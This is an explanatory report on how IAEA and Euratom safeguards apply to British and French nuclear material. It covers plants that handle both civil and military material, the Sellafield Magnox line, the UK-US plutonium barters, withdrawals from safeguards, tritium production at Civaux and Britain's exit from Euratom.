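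Britain and France both adopted modified versions of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Britain signed its protocol in September 1998, and it took effect on 30 April 2004, according to the UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005). France's took effect on the same day. The protocols are mainly meant to help the agency detect secret nuclear work in other countries. Britain and France declare, for example, exports of specialised nuclear equipment and certain research with partners in non-nuclear-weapon states. If a French laboratory reports a joint enrichment project and its foreign partner does not, the agency has reason to question the partner. It can also request access in Britain or France to follow up such information, but the protocols do not open the weapons programmes to inspection.

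In 2019 the agency received 19 declarations from France and 12 from Britain under these protocols, and made no complementary access visits in any of the five nuclear-weapon states. Bonino and Oddou list complementary access among the latest developments in France, so the right has had some practical use. Most of the protocols' value, however, lies in the declarations, which the agency can collect with little effort and compare with what other countries report.

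### Are the offers symbolic?

The offers are close to symbolic as a check on the nuclear-weapon states, because each government can withdraw plants or material and the IAEA's yearly conclusion allows for this. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA found that material in the selected plants of the five states had stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A state could withdraw plutonium for a warhead, follow the notification procedure and still receive that conclusion.

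The original defence of the offers was that they spread the burden of inspection. Within Europe, Euratom spreads it far more thoroughly than they do. Bonino and Oddou describe its controls in France as identical to those in member states without nuclear weapons, so a German company could hardly complain that its French competitor escaped inspection. The IAEA makes a difference mainly in enrichment. Urenco, which runs Capenhurst, also has plants in Germany and the Netherlands, and IAEA inspectors visit all three countries. Outside Europe the argument is weak. A Japanese company competing with an American one gains little when the IAEA inspects one American plant out of 273.

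Defenders also say that the offers give inspectors experience of large, complicated plants that few other countries have. This is plausible for enrichment plants and plutonium stores, where inspectors spend most of their time. It is less convincing for reprocessing, because the French plant was inspected only once in 2019, for 12 inspector-days. That was long enough to introduce inspectors to the plant but hardly long enough to train them to measure its plutonium.

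The IAEA agreements are more useful to foreign suppliers than to anyone worried about British or French weapons. A country that sells uranium to France may want an inspectorate in which Europeans do not make the final decisions, and Euratom alone cannot provide that. Suppliers also have some protection against the right to withdraw material from safeguards. The British government told Parliament in 1983 that it could not withdraw anything it had bought under a promise of civil use, whatever its defence needs.

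## Plants that handle both civil and military material

Euratom's inspectors have to account for civil material even in plants that also supply the weapons programme. Such plants exist because reprocessing and enrichment are expensive, and a country with a modest arsenal may not want to build separate plants for civil and military use. For years, Britain dissolved spent fuel from its power stations and its military reactors in the same plant at Sellafield. Inspectors in such a plant have to track the civil plutonium without learning how much the weapons programme receives.

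### Three classes of material

Article 39 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation sets the rules for these plants, and now concerns only France. The regulation covers civil material but not material that France has assigned to defence. For material "liable to be assigned to meet defence requirements", which France has not assigned but might, France and the Commission agree how far the regulation applies and by what procedures. The same classes apply to plants and parts of plants, so inspectors can have access to one building on a site but not to the one next to it.

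The regulation does not define "liable". Its preamble mentions materials that may become involved in "the production cycle for defence needs", which could mean only material in plants that already take part in weapons work, or could include any uranium in France that came without a promise of peaceful use. The agreed terms presumably specify which reading applies, and this determines how much French material comes under negotiated rules instead of the ordinary ones.

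Some plants handle only civil material at certain times and only material liable to be assigned to defence at others. Their operators must still declare the plant's technical characteristics, and the Commission still sets rules for each plant. The same duties apply where a plant handles civil and defence material at the same time, but the state can then claim exceptions for national security. For example, it might withhold a drawing of the defence line.

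The ordinary accounting rules apply to all civil material in both kinds of plant, and Article 39 allows no national security exception to them. The state may keep part of a building secret, but it may not use that secrecy to leave civil plutonium out of the accounts.

Neither the rule on alternating use nor the rule on simultaneous use exactly fits a plant that alternates between civil fuel and fuel already assigned to defence. The rule on alternating use mentions only material liable to be assigned, while the rule on simultaneous use also mentions material already assigned.

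### What changed between 1976 and 2025

Article 35 of *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) already contained the three classes and both rules for shared plants. Article 34 of the 2005 regulation repeated them almost word for word. It also exempted Britain and France from giving advance notice before processing old nuclear waste, and from reporting each year where they had moved certain treated waste. The European Commission made more changes in 2025.

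| Subject | 1976 and 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for what is liable to be assigned | The Commission defines them, in consultation and agreement with the state | The Commission and the state agree them |
| Civil material under those terms | Not mentioned | Inspectors can still apply safeguards to it |
| Plants being dismantled | Not mentioned | The terms must cover them |
| Shipping documents | No special rule | Inspectors may accept other records, case by case |
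| Simultaneous use of a plant | Producing, treating, separating, reprocessing or otherwise using material | Storing it as well |

Who sets the terms has changed only slightly, because the Commission always needed the state's agreement. The new sentence on civil material matters more, because it prevents a government from arguing that the terms negotiated for a partly military plant override the Commission's duty to check the civil material there.

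The clause on dismantling covers the uranium and plutonium that workers recover when they take apart an old plant, where material has stuck to the equipment for years. If the plant once served both programmes, somebody has to assign each kilogram to the civil or the military account. The concession on shipping documents probably exists because they can reveal the address of a defence plant or the timing of its deliveries.

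### One plant with two customers

A hypothetical reprocessing plant dissolves 600 tonnes of civil fuel and 100 tonnes of defence fuel a year. The civil fuel contains 3 kg of plutonium per tonne, and the defence fuel contains 1 kg per tonne because it left its reactor early. Losses are ignored.

| | Fuel | Plutonium it contains | Share if the operator divides by weight of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 600 tonnes | 1,800 kg | 1,629 kg |
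| Defence | 100 tonnes | 100 kg | 271 kg |
| Total | 700 tonnes | 1,900 kg | 1,900 kg |

If the plant mixes the two fuels, 1,900 kg of plutonium comes out together and the operator has to divide it by calculation. Dividing it by weight of fuel would give the weapons programme 171 kg too much, enough for 21 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The operator of Sellafield may have used this method. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a history published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2000, says the operator allocated plutonium to its customers by the amount of fuel reprocessed in a financial year. If "amount" meant weight, the division was fair only when all customers' fuel contained the same proportion of plutonium.

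An inspector outside the plant sees 600 tonnes of civil fuel go in and 1,629 kg of plutonium arrive in the civil store. To know that this is too little plutonium, the inspector needs an independent figure for how much the fuel contained. The reactor's operator can calculate one, but a 5% uncertainty would be 90 kg, nearly as much as the whole defence output. Measuring the dissolved civil fuel in a tank, before it mixes with the defence fuel, would give a better figure, but that tank is inside the area the state wants to keep secret.

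The state has a reason for secrecy, because anyone who can measure the combined output can subtract the civil share and work out how much is left for weapons. If each figure had an independent error of 1%, the inspector would estimate the defence output at 100 kg, give or take about 26 kg.

Measurement errors also occur in purely civil plants, but a thief there has to get the plutonium past seals and cameras. In a shared plant, material can lawfully leave through the defence line, which inspectors cannot watch.

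Mixing also makes the defence plutonium less useful for weapons. Suppose the heavier isotope plutonium-240 makes up 25% of the civil plutonium and 5% of the defence plutonium. The mixture would contain 24%, and Britain classes anything above 8% as reactor grade. A weapon designer with better material available would therefore have little interest in the 171 kg, although it would still be direct-use material. To produce weapons-grade plutonium, a plant has to process the defence fuel separately.

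If the plant alternates between civil and defence fuel, inspectors can measure everything during the civil run and leave before the defence run. At a steady rate, 100 tonnes would take about seven weeks to process, so the length of the defence run indicates roughly how much fuel was processed but not how much plutonium it contained.

Some plutonium stays in the pipes and tanks each time the plant switches between civil and defence material. If the civil run leaves 15 kg behind and the defence run leaves 5 kg, the weapons programme has gained 10 kg. The operator could also exchange 50 kg of ordinary reactor plutonium for 50 kg from civil fuel that left its reactor early. The weights would balance, but the weapons programme would have plutonium better suited to weapons. Inspectors therefore need to measure what is in the plant before and after each run, and to check the isotopes as well as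 the weight.

### Sellafield's Magnox line

The Magnox reprocessing line at Sellafield took fuel from Britain's first generation of gas-cooled reactors. Some came from ordinary power stations, and some from Calder Hall and Chapelcross, two stations that also made plutonium for weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence says Sellafield at first processed weapons-grade fuel in separate campaigns to keep the plutonium pure. It later processed civil and military fuel together.

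Before joining Euratom in 1973, Britain told it that some areas would be closed to inspectors, according to Hansard (1985). For the next thirteen years, inspectors could not enter the line. They had access to the civil reactors that sent the fuel and to the stores that received the plutonium, and they received reports of all civil material entering or leaving the line. A minister said in Hansard (1984) that an inspection regime inside "would reveal classified information on the production of military material".

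The Commission's 1976 regulation allowed national security exceptions to the description of a plant that handled both civil and military material, but not to the accounting for the civil material inside. However, most of the detailed accounting duties took effect at a plant only once the Commission had adopted rules for it, and Britain and the Commission could not agree on a regime for Sellafield. Britain made a proposal for Sellafield in February 1981 and one for Springfields, a uranium works that also handled both kinds of material, in August 1982. By March 1985 Britain had received no written reply to either, although talks were under way (Hansard, 1985).

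In June 1986 the energy secretary, Peter Walker, announced an agreement on Sellafield. According to Hansard's *Magnox reprocessing plant, Sellafield*, the plant would stop mixing civil and military fuel that year and then process them in turn. Inspectors would receive monthly accounts, see the records and the civil material, check stocks before and after processing, and take samples to determine isotopic composition. The aim was to verify "no net gain to the non-civil cycle in either quantity or quality". Inspectors had to establish that none of the weapons programme's plutonium had come from the civil side, but they did not need to know how much plutonium the programme had.

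Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this worked. Walker refused to publish the agreement, which existed only as "a series of informal working documents", and said Euratom did not usually publish such arrangements (Hansard 1986). Three years later, MPs asked how inspectors had checked civil material during the last months of mixing, and the minister replied that this was a matter for the Commission (Hansard 1989).

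Military reprocessing came under inspection in the mid-1990s, although official accounts give different dates. Hansard's *Plutonium discharges* says that all plutonium recovered from Calder Hall and Chapelcross fuel since May 1995 was under Euratom safeguards. In Hansard (2000), a minister dates safeguards on all British reprocessing from March 1996. The Ministry of Defence attributes the change for Chapelcross fuel to a defence review in 1998. The dates may differ because safeguards were applied first to the separated plutonium, then to reprocessing, and finally to fuel arriving at the site.

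The line closed in July 2022, but cleaning it out still yields nuclear material. *Sellafield* (2026), by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes an inspection of the plant's accounts in November 2025. The inspectors chose this plant partly because they expected workers to recover material that the accounts had listed as stuck in the equipment.

### Calder Hall and Chapelcross

Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site, started up in 1956, and Chapelcross, in southern Scotland, in 1958. Each had four reactors that could make plutonium for weapons and electricity for the grid. When the weapons programme did not need them, the operator ran them for electricity and left the fuel in the reactors longer. They remained on standby for defence and used only uranium that was not under safeguards.

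This is separation by time within a reactor, but it did not lead to inspection. Britain excluded both stations from its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA for national security reasons, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1985).

The UK Ministry of Defence also kept inspectors away from reactor-grade plutonium that it says it never needed for weapons. The two stations had produced a stock of about 4.1 tonnes by 1998, which stayed at Sellafield. The ministry excluded inspectors because anyone who knew the size of this stock and the reactors' capacity could have estimated how much weapons-grade plutonium the reactors had made.

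In April 1995 Britain announced that it had stopped making fissile material for explosives, and Calder Hall then came under Euratom safeguards. The Chapelcross reactors did not, because they were still making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*. They also continued to produce plutonium. Under the later arrangement, inspectors could account for the fuel only when it reached Sellafield, so they had to rely on the operator for its earlier history. Martiniussen (2002) reported for the environmental group Bellona that Chapelcross was due to shut down completely by March 2005.

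Official lists of inspected sites obscured this distinction by including Chapelcross, whose reactors were closed to inspectors. The site appears in the 1979 list of British plants that the European Commission sent to the Council, with a note that parts of some sites were excluded. In Hansard (1998), a trade minister listed Chapelcross again and said that no nuclear facility under her department was outside international safeguards.

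### Civil work at a weapons plant

Aldermaston, where Britain makes its warheads, also made fuel for civil research reactors. The plutonium for this work should have come under Euratom safeguards from 1973. Britain kept it out to protect secret information and buildings on the site, according to the UK Ministry of Defence.

The ministry later calculated that Aldermaston had sent other research sites 2,386 kg more plutonium than it had received from them. It took this as a sign that, as far as its study could determine, no civil plutonium had gone into weapons. The evidence is weak because most of Aldermaston's plutonium came from Sellafield, which processed civil and military fuel together for years. Shipments to research sites do little to show whether the incoming plutonium came from civil or military fuel.

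### Marcoule and Pierrelatte

The French record is much thinner. Marcoule, on the Rhône, began operating in 1956 and produced France's first plutonium for weapons. Its reprocessing plant, UP1, served military reactors and later also took fuel from civil power stations, making it the nearest French equivalent of the Magnox line. UP1 closed in 1997. France built a military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, further up the river, after failing to get a European one. The plant stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1996.

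There seems to be no public record of when Euratom inspectors first entered either site, or of what they could check at UP1 while it handled both civil and military fuel. The Commission's rules entitled them to an account of the civil material. This entitlement did not guarantee access at Sellafield, so it would be unsafe to assume that the inspectors had access here.

Marcoule is now divided into civil installations and a defence installation. According to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, the civil ones include the Atalante laboratory, the closed Phénix reactor and a waste store under construction. The defence installation is made up of several separate facilities and has its own safety authority. Euratom's inspectors can check the civil buildings without entering the defence ones, but they need reliable records of anything that moves between the two.

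The difficulty does not arise at UP3, France's large commercial reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy. The plant has been under Euratom safeguards since it started up in 1989, and its four accounting areas are laid out to suit both inspectors and operator, according to *Safeguards for radioactive wastes from spent fuel reprocessing at UP3*.

### Separation by site, by time or by bookkeeping

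Bookkeeping alone was the least effective way to safeguard these plants. Until 1986, the civil accounts for material entering and leaving a plant at Sellafield could balance, but inspectors were not allowed inside. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that the records cannot show what happened to the actual atoms of civil fuel. It compares the system to financial accounting, which keeps each customer's balance right without tracing individual banknotes. That is a reasonable way to settle ownership, but Euratom's inspectors could see only the civil accounts, whereas a bank's auditors can examine all of the bank's accounts.

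The military accounts also had gaps. When the ministry audited Aldermaston's plutonium, it found 0.29 tonnes more than the surviving records could explain, enough for about 36 bombs. It blamed poor early records. A surplus is less worrying than a shortage, but an error of that size could conceal a large transfer from the civil side.

Processing civil and defence fuel in separate campaigns was a clear improvement, because inspectors could measure civil plutonium inside the plant while the defence fuel was elsewhere. The method still relied on good measurements at each changeover, and no published results show how good they were. Britain could have adopted it for inspectors long before it did, since Sellafield had run separate campaigns years earlier, when the weapons programme needed pure plutonium.

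Safeguards worked best where civil and military material went through separate plants. According to Hansard, Euratom had continuous access to Dounreay, a Scottish site that reprocessed civil fuel, from the day Britain joined, while it waited thirteen years for access to the Magnox line. The plants can share a site, as at Marcoule, because inspections can be done building by building. Separate plants are also the most expensive solution. When an MP asked in 1986 what it would cost to separate civil and military work at Sellafield completely, the minister gave no figure and pointed to the new agreement for the two to take turns.

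Even that agreement left the defence runs closed to inspectors. They could follow everything that went through the Magnox line only after Britain had stopped making plutonium for weapons and no longer needed to hide how much it was producing.

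## How material moves between civil and military use

Under Article 14 of its 1978 agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, Britain could withdraw civil material from safeguards for reasons of national security. It could also move material from defence stocks to civil ones, as it did in 1998 in the largest known transfer of plutonium between the two since it joined Euratom.

### Withdrawals from safeguards

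Britain had to notify both inspectorates before it withdrew material from safeguards. A minister told Parliament that the government supplied the details in advance and in confidence (Hansard, 1992). The government later published a table of its notifications by year, type of material, quantity and reason (Hansard, 2000), so it must have recorded these details at the time.

Most withdrawals were either temporary or very small. In a temporary withdrawal, civil material went to a Ministry of Defence site for processing, then returned to safeguards at a civil site. Most permanent withdrawals involved depleted uranium for shielding radioactive sources, or small amounts of material for research and analysis, according to Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*.

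In 1989 a minister admitted to Parliament that Britain had made both temporary and permanent withdrawals, but said that giving details of the permanent ones would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1989). In January 1994 the government reported 571 withdrawal notifications since May 1979, or about 39 a year. By July 1998 the total since the agreement began was 591 (Hansard, 1998). Britain had therefore sent at most 20 in the intervening four and a half years, so the rate had dropped sharply before the government announced any limit.

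Plutonium accounted for 70 of the notifications up to February 1994. The minister said in Hansard (1994) that these were either small samples or parts of temporary exchanges, which took no net plutonium out of safeguards. A net transfer of zero by weight does not show that the plutonium returned was of the same quality. If the ministry borrowed 10 kg of plutonium well suited to weapons and returned 10 kg of ordinary reactor plutonium, the net transfer would still be zero. There is no evidence that it did this, but the published answer does not rule it out.

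The number of notifications is a poor guide to how much material left. Ministers described only "the majority" of them, and a few large withdrawals could outweigh hundreds of small ones. Barnham (2006), in *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, cites the government's July 2000 paper for the claim that thousands of tonnes of depleted uranium left the civil programme in the 1980s. Barnham, a physicist at Imperial College London and a critic of British policy, says the uranium went into munitions and armour and was used in making tritium for warheads. By the Commission's measure, 1,000 tonnes of depleted uranium count as much as 50 kg of plutonium, although depleted uranium cannot be made into a nuclear explosive without first being irradiated in a reactor.

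Material can also leave the accounts without going to the military. Under the 1976 regulation, the Commission could exempt users from reporting material they used only for non-nuclear purposes, as a minister explained in Hansard (1993).

### Magnox plutonium for America

The longest dispute about British civil plutonium concerns exports that mostly took place before Britain joined Euratom. In 1958 Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on atomic energy. According to Lowry's *Puzzled by plutonium* (2014), they amended it in May 1959 to allow the exchange of plutonium and enriched uranium for military purposes. Lowry, a critic of the arrangement, also quotes the minister Reginald Maudling telling Parliament that the government was having three civil power stations modified "solely as a precaution for defence purposes". The modifications would let the stations make military-grade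 plutonium if the government later decided it needed some.

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in a three-part exchange, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. In return it received 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for defence.

| Barter | Years | Plutonium | Source | American use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Some military use before 1964 |
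| B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Included plutonium from civil Magnox stations | Civil plutonium kept out of weapons, according to American assurances |
| C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Some in nuclear weapons |

The argument is mainly about Barter B, because it included plutonium from the public electricity boards' power stations. In April 1964 the prime minister told Parliament that the United States had no intention of using this plutonium in weapons. The US government confirmed in 1984 that it had not. Britain had no inspectors of its own to check, and plutonium sent under the defence agreement did not travel under safeguards, as a minister acknowledged in Hansard (1994). Britain also lent some plutonium outside the barters, according to Hansard (1995).

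Ministers named one civil use of the plutonium, saying the Americans had turned a "sizeable quantity" of it into californium, a radioactive element with medical uses (Hansard, 1983). Each gram of californium took 100 kg of plutonium, and the Americans made a little over two grams, so this used somewhat more than 200 kg, or about a twentieth of the Barter B plutonium. The Ministry of Defence also lists reactor research as a use but does not say how much plutonium it took.

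In the same answers of 1983, the minister said the plutonium exports had benefited the British defence programme because Britain obtained enriched uranium in exchange. Plutonium from civil power stations had therefore helped Britain obtain uranium for military use, even if none of that plutonium entered an American warhead. A safeguards system that only tracks material would not detect this benefit, because the plutonium could stay in peaceful use while the military received something else of equal value.

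#### How much went, and from which reactors

The quantity exported was secret for decades because it could have revealed how much enriched uranium Britain had received. Campaigners raised the matter at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1984, where the civil nuclear industry put the exports at 4,000 kg. In February 1996 the American energy department disclosed a figure of 5,360 kg. The parliamentary motion *British And American Plutonium Imports And Exports* (Purchase, 1996) described the 1,360 kg difference as enough for at least 350 warheads and demanded full figures. It received 49 signatures.

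The later breakdown suggests an explanation that doesn't involve missing plutonium. Barters A and C totalled 1.3 tonnes, almost exactly the difference, so the industry's figure probably covered only Barter B. But the motion presents the 4,000 kg as a figure for total exports under the agreement, which ministers had never contradicted, and MPs learned only from a later American publication that it was too low.

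Barnham and three colleagues had tried to work out the civil share from the electricity the Magnox stations had generated. For the fuel that the civil stations discharged between April 1983 and March 1986, their model gave 7.37 tonnes of plutonium, which closely matched the government's figure of 7.5 tonnes. They then subtracted the civil plutonium in official figures from their estimate of total production, and took the remainder to be what had gone to the United States. After correcting for plutonium in solid waste, Barnham put it at 5.4 tonnes, give or take 0.8.

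He cites the American figure of 5.4 tonnes as confirmation of this estimate, but his estimate covers only civil plutonium, while the American total includes at least 1.3 tonnes from Calder Hall and Chapelcross. Civil stations could have supplied at most 4.1 tonnes of this total. His estimate is therefore at least 1.3 tonnes too high, unless some civil plutonium went somewhere else. An error of that size is possible, though it is more than one and a half times his stated uncertainty.

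#### Civil plutonium in British warheads

Barnham also claims that 11% of the plutonium in British warheads came from civil reactors. His group had estimated that the civil stations produced 0.36 ± 0.11 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, but the government said in 1983 that the civil stockpile contained none. In 2000 the Ministry of Defence published two figures within that range: the unexplained surplus of 0.29 tonnes at Aldermaston, and 0.37 tonnes that Aldermaston had received from sites not identified in its records. Barnham concluded that this was the missing civil plutonium.

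The match is weak evidence because Barnham's estimate fits any quantity between 0.25 and 0.47 tonnes, and the ministry attributes the unidentified deliveries to a few records from the early years. Weapons-grade plutonium may also be absent from the civil stockpile for another reason. The minister said in 1983 that early fuel from Wylfa, one of the stations, had contained plutonium with few heavy isotopes, but that Sellafield had processed most of it with other Magnox fuel, so the resulting plutonium no longer had "a separate existence". However, the ministry cannot disprove Barnham's claim, because Sellafield processed civil and military fuel together.

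Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests* reports that British Nuclear Fuels confirmed the use of "civilian grade" plutonium from Calder Hall and Chapelcross in a 1962 American bomb test in Nevada. But those were the two stations that also served the weapons programme. The Ministry of Defence considers it extremely unlikely that plutonium from the purely civil stations reached the United States before 1964, because the earliest of them started up only in August 1961 and the fuel had to be used, cooled, reprocessed and shipped. The test is stronger evidence that plutonium from power stations can be used in bombs than that Britain diverted civil material.

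None of the three barters shows a failure by Euratom's inspectors, because Barters A and B ended before Britain joined Euratom and Barter C used plutonium from reactors outside safeguards. According to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1985), Britain's civil exports since 1971 have been subject to agreements that allow only peaceful use. A note in Hansard (1982) shows that these exports included plutonium from the military reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross, so material also moved from military to civil use.

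### The 1998 transfer

In July 1998 the new Labour government's *Strategic Defence Review* (1998) cut the planned number of warheads and declared for the first time how much nuclear material Britain held outside safeguards. Britain reported the same tonnages to the IAEA two months later, in the agency's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998).

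| Material | Held outside safeguards | Declared surplus for transfer to safeguards | Kept for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| High enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None | 21.9 tonnes |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | Over 9,000 tonnes | Under 6,000 tonnes |

Britain gave up 58% of its unsafeguarded plutonium, but this included only 0.3 of its 3.5 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, or about 9%. The other 4.1 tonnes it gave up was the reactor-grade plutonium from Calder Hall and Chapelcross that the military had never needed. The high enriched uranium that the smaller arsenal no longer required went to the navy as submarine fuel, so it remained outside safeguards.

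Britain transferred most of the material quickly because it did not have to be moved. During July and August 1998 Britain brought the plutonium at Sellafield under safeguards, along with about 9,000 tonnes of uranium at five sites. Euratom added the material to its routine inspections there. The weapons-grade plutonium was at Aldermaston, where inspectors had no access, so Britain had to send it to Sellafield first. By March 2000 it had moved only 73 of the 300 kg, according to Hansard (2000). The transfers had cost the defence budget £524,000 by then.

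The review also limited withdrawals of material from safeguards. Britain would stop withdrawing material for nuclear weapons, and would withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives, such as items for calibrating instruments. The defence secretary confirmed in Hansard (1998) that Britain would publish the details each year, but not in advance. All planned reprocessing and enrichment would take place under safeguards.

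These limits are government policy. Britain told the IAEA that it was keeping its legal right to withdraw material for national security reasons. It also kept the right to resume making fissile material outside safeguards until states agreed on a treaty banning its production for weapons. A later government could therefore drop the policy without breaking the safeguards agreement.

The published record is consistent with the policy. In 2025 Britain sent 26 notifications for a total of 408 kg of depleted uranium, according to ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)*. The uranium formed part of shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while replacing old radioactive sources, so it was due to return. Three other notifications covered 5 g of uranium and less than a milligram of other material. The 29 notifications covered less than half a tonne of material,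 although their number was not far below the yearly average of the 1980s.

Withdrawals of weapons-usable material have been very small. In 2018 Britain withdrew 1.6 g of high enriched uranium for radiation detectors, according to ONR's *Withdrawals for 2018 (from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2018)*. One notification in ONR's *Withdrawals for 2022 (from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2022)* covered 43.85 g of plutonium, about 0.5% of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Defence sites obtain such material from civil organisations because no plant outside safeguards has it in the right form and quantity.

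### Conditions that foreign suppliers attach

Some civil material cannot lawfully go to the military, even if its owner and the government both want it to, because a foreign supplier sold it on condition of peaceful use. The Commission enforces such conditions under Article 77(b) of the Euratom Treaty, using the codes that follow the material through the accounts. Inspectors need to establish that the whole coded quantity is still on the civil side, or that the operator has used it up or exported it under the agreed terms, which they can do without entering a weapons plant.

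What a condition covers depends on its wording and date. The Canadian-American agreement of 1955 did not rule out military use. About 252 kg of plutonium from Canadian spent fuel went to the Savannah River site in South Carolina and became part of the material for American nuclear weapons, according to an American text reproduced in CCNR's *Canadian Plutonium Sold*. In March 1976 the United States guaranteed that it would not use Canadian uranium in nuclear explosives. The guarantee also covered "subsequent generations of fissile materials derived therefrom", which include plutonium made from the uranium in a reactor.

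The United States has a category of "restricted use" plutonium, which it may not put into weapons. The restrictions come from treaties, legislation and policy agreements with other governments, according to the US Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. The category includes some material from American companies as well as from abroad. The government could use plutonium from its own civil industry in weapons until Congress prohibited this in 1983. The Euratom Treaty imposes no similar ban on plutonium that France makes from uranium that carries no conditions on its use.

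Peaceful-use conditions on imported uranium do not stop the imports from helping a weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country's power stations need 100 tonnes of uranium a year, and it has 60 tonnes imported under such conditions and 40 tonnes of its own, so it has none to spare for defence. If it imports another 40 tonnes under the same conditions, the power stations can run entirely on foreign uranium and the military can have the domestic 40 tonnes. The imported uranium stays in peaceful use, so the Commission would have no breach to punish.

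### French practice and Civaux

Much less is known about withdrawals in France, which has no public record comparable to Britain's yearly statements. For 2019 the IAEA reported no withdrawals from the three French plants it had selected, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*, but that finding doesn't cover the rest of the industry. Euratom's inspectors cover the other civil plants and should know what has left them for defence, but the Commission does not publish those figures.

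*The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026), by a retired French general, reports that on 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in the number of French warheads and an end to transparency about the arsenal. More warheads may not require new plutonium, since France can use what it produced for weapons before it closed the UP1 plant at Marcoule in 1997. If that were not enough, the safeguards rules would allow France to assign civil plutonium to defence, provided no supplier had attached conditions to it.

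Tritium boosts the power of a warhead. About 5.5% of it decays every year, so France needs a regular supply even to maintain an arsenal of constant size. In March 2024 the armed forces ministry and EDF, the state-owned electricity company, announced a plan to produce it at Civaux, a civil nuclear power station in western France. EDF would place material containing lithium in the reactors, where neutrons from the fuel would turn some of the lithium into tritium. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, would then extract the tritium for the weapons programme.

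The plan to make tritium for weapons at the Civaux civil power station would not take any uranium or plutonium out of safeguards. Tritium and lithium are not nuclear material under Euratom's rules, so operators do not have to account for them. Inspectors could go on counting the fuel as before, and their accounts would balance. Britain, by contrast, kept the reactors that made tritium at Chapelcross out of safeguards altogether.

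If EDF used uranium that a supplier had sold for peaceful purposes, the supplier might object that its uranium was helping to make weapons, even though all of it stayed in a civil reactor. Whether the objection was valid would depend on the wording of the agreement. The United States avoids this problem by using uranium free of peaceful-use conditions at the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, where it makes tritium. EDF could do the same, and it might not need different fuel, because the Commission can allow an operator to exchange the codes on equivalent quantities of uranium.

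### What inspection promises when a state can take material out

Under Article 1 of the agreement Britain has had with the IAEA since leaving Euratom, the purpose of inspection is to verify that civil material is not withdrawn from civil activities "except as provided for in this Agreement". Inspectors can therefore tell other governments that Britain has not removed material without giving notice, but they cannot promise that Britain will keep the material in civil use.

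Euratom safeguards offer only a weak assurance to anyone who wants to limit the British or French arsenal. If either state gave notice and turned civil plutonium into warheads, the inspectors' earlier work would not slow it down, and might even help it by providing well-checked figures for how much plutonium was available.

But the right to withdraw material also makes the accounts more reliable. A state that needs material for defence can remove it openly, so it has less reason to falsify a shipment or record missing material as measurement error. Without that right, a government in a crisis would have to choose between going without the material, deceiving the inspectors and leaving the agreement. If it deceived them, foreign suppliers could no longer rely on the accounts either.

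Giving notice of a withdrawal also has political consequences, which depend on who is told. If Britain withdrew plutonium for weapons today, it would have to publish the fact within about a year or abandon the policy it announced in 1998. Other states could infer from either that the arsenal might be growing, and would have grounds to object. The consequences were much smaller before 1998. A government that took 8 kg of plutonium for a warhead in 1985 would have had to inform the IAEA and the Commission, but could have refused to tell Parliament.

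## What Britain kept when it left Euratom

Britain accepted Euratom's inspectors in 1973 as one of the conditions of joining the European Communities. That reason no longer applied once it left, and the NPT did not oblige a nuclear-weapon state to accept any inspection. The government nevertheless replaced almost every part of the system before Euratom safeguards ended on 31 December 2020. British law still requires holders of civil nuclear material to account for it, but British officials now do most of the checking, and they make far fewer inspections than Euratom did.

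### Leaving Euratom along with the EU

The referendum of June 2016 asked voters whether Britain should remain in the European Union and did not mention Euratom. On 29 March 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May wrote to Donald Tusk, the president of the European Council, to give notice that Britain would leave both. She acted under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets a member leave, and Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty, which applies Article 50 to Euratom.

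Lawyers disagreed about whether leaving the EU meant leaving Euratom. Sudakovova describes two readings of Article 50. Under the first, a state can use it to leave the EU, Euratom or both. Under the second, a state that leaves the EU must also leave Euratom. Silke Goldberg, an energy lawyer whom Sudakovova cites, argued that the government's decision to leave Euratom was mainly political. Euratom has its own legal personality, and neither the ballot question nor the debate before the vote dealt with it. In her view, the government simply did not want to accept the jurisdiction of a non-British institution.

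The Court of Justice was the main obstacle to Britain staying in Euratom. May had promised in January 2017 to end the Court's jurisdiction in Britain, but Euratom relies on the Court to enforce safeguards, so Britain could not have stayed a full member without accepting that jurisdiction. Defence had little to do with the objection, since the Court had ruled for Britain in both Royal Navy cases.

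Staying would also have been awkward in practice, because Euratom shares its institutions with the EU. A country that belonged only to Euratom would have had no commissioner, no members of the European Parliament and no vote among ministers, unless the other members agreed to special arrangements. Goldberg may be right that the law left Britain a choice, but to stay in Euratom it would have needed a new agreement with 27 governments as well as a different withdrawal letter.

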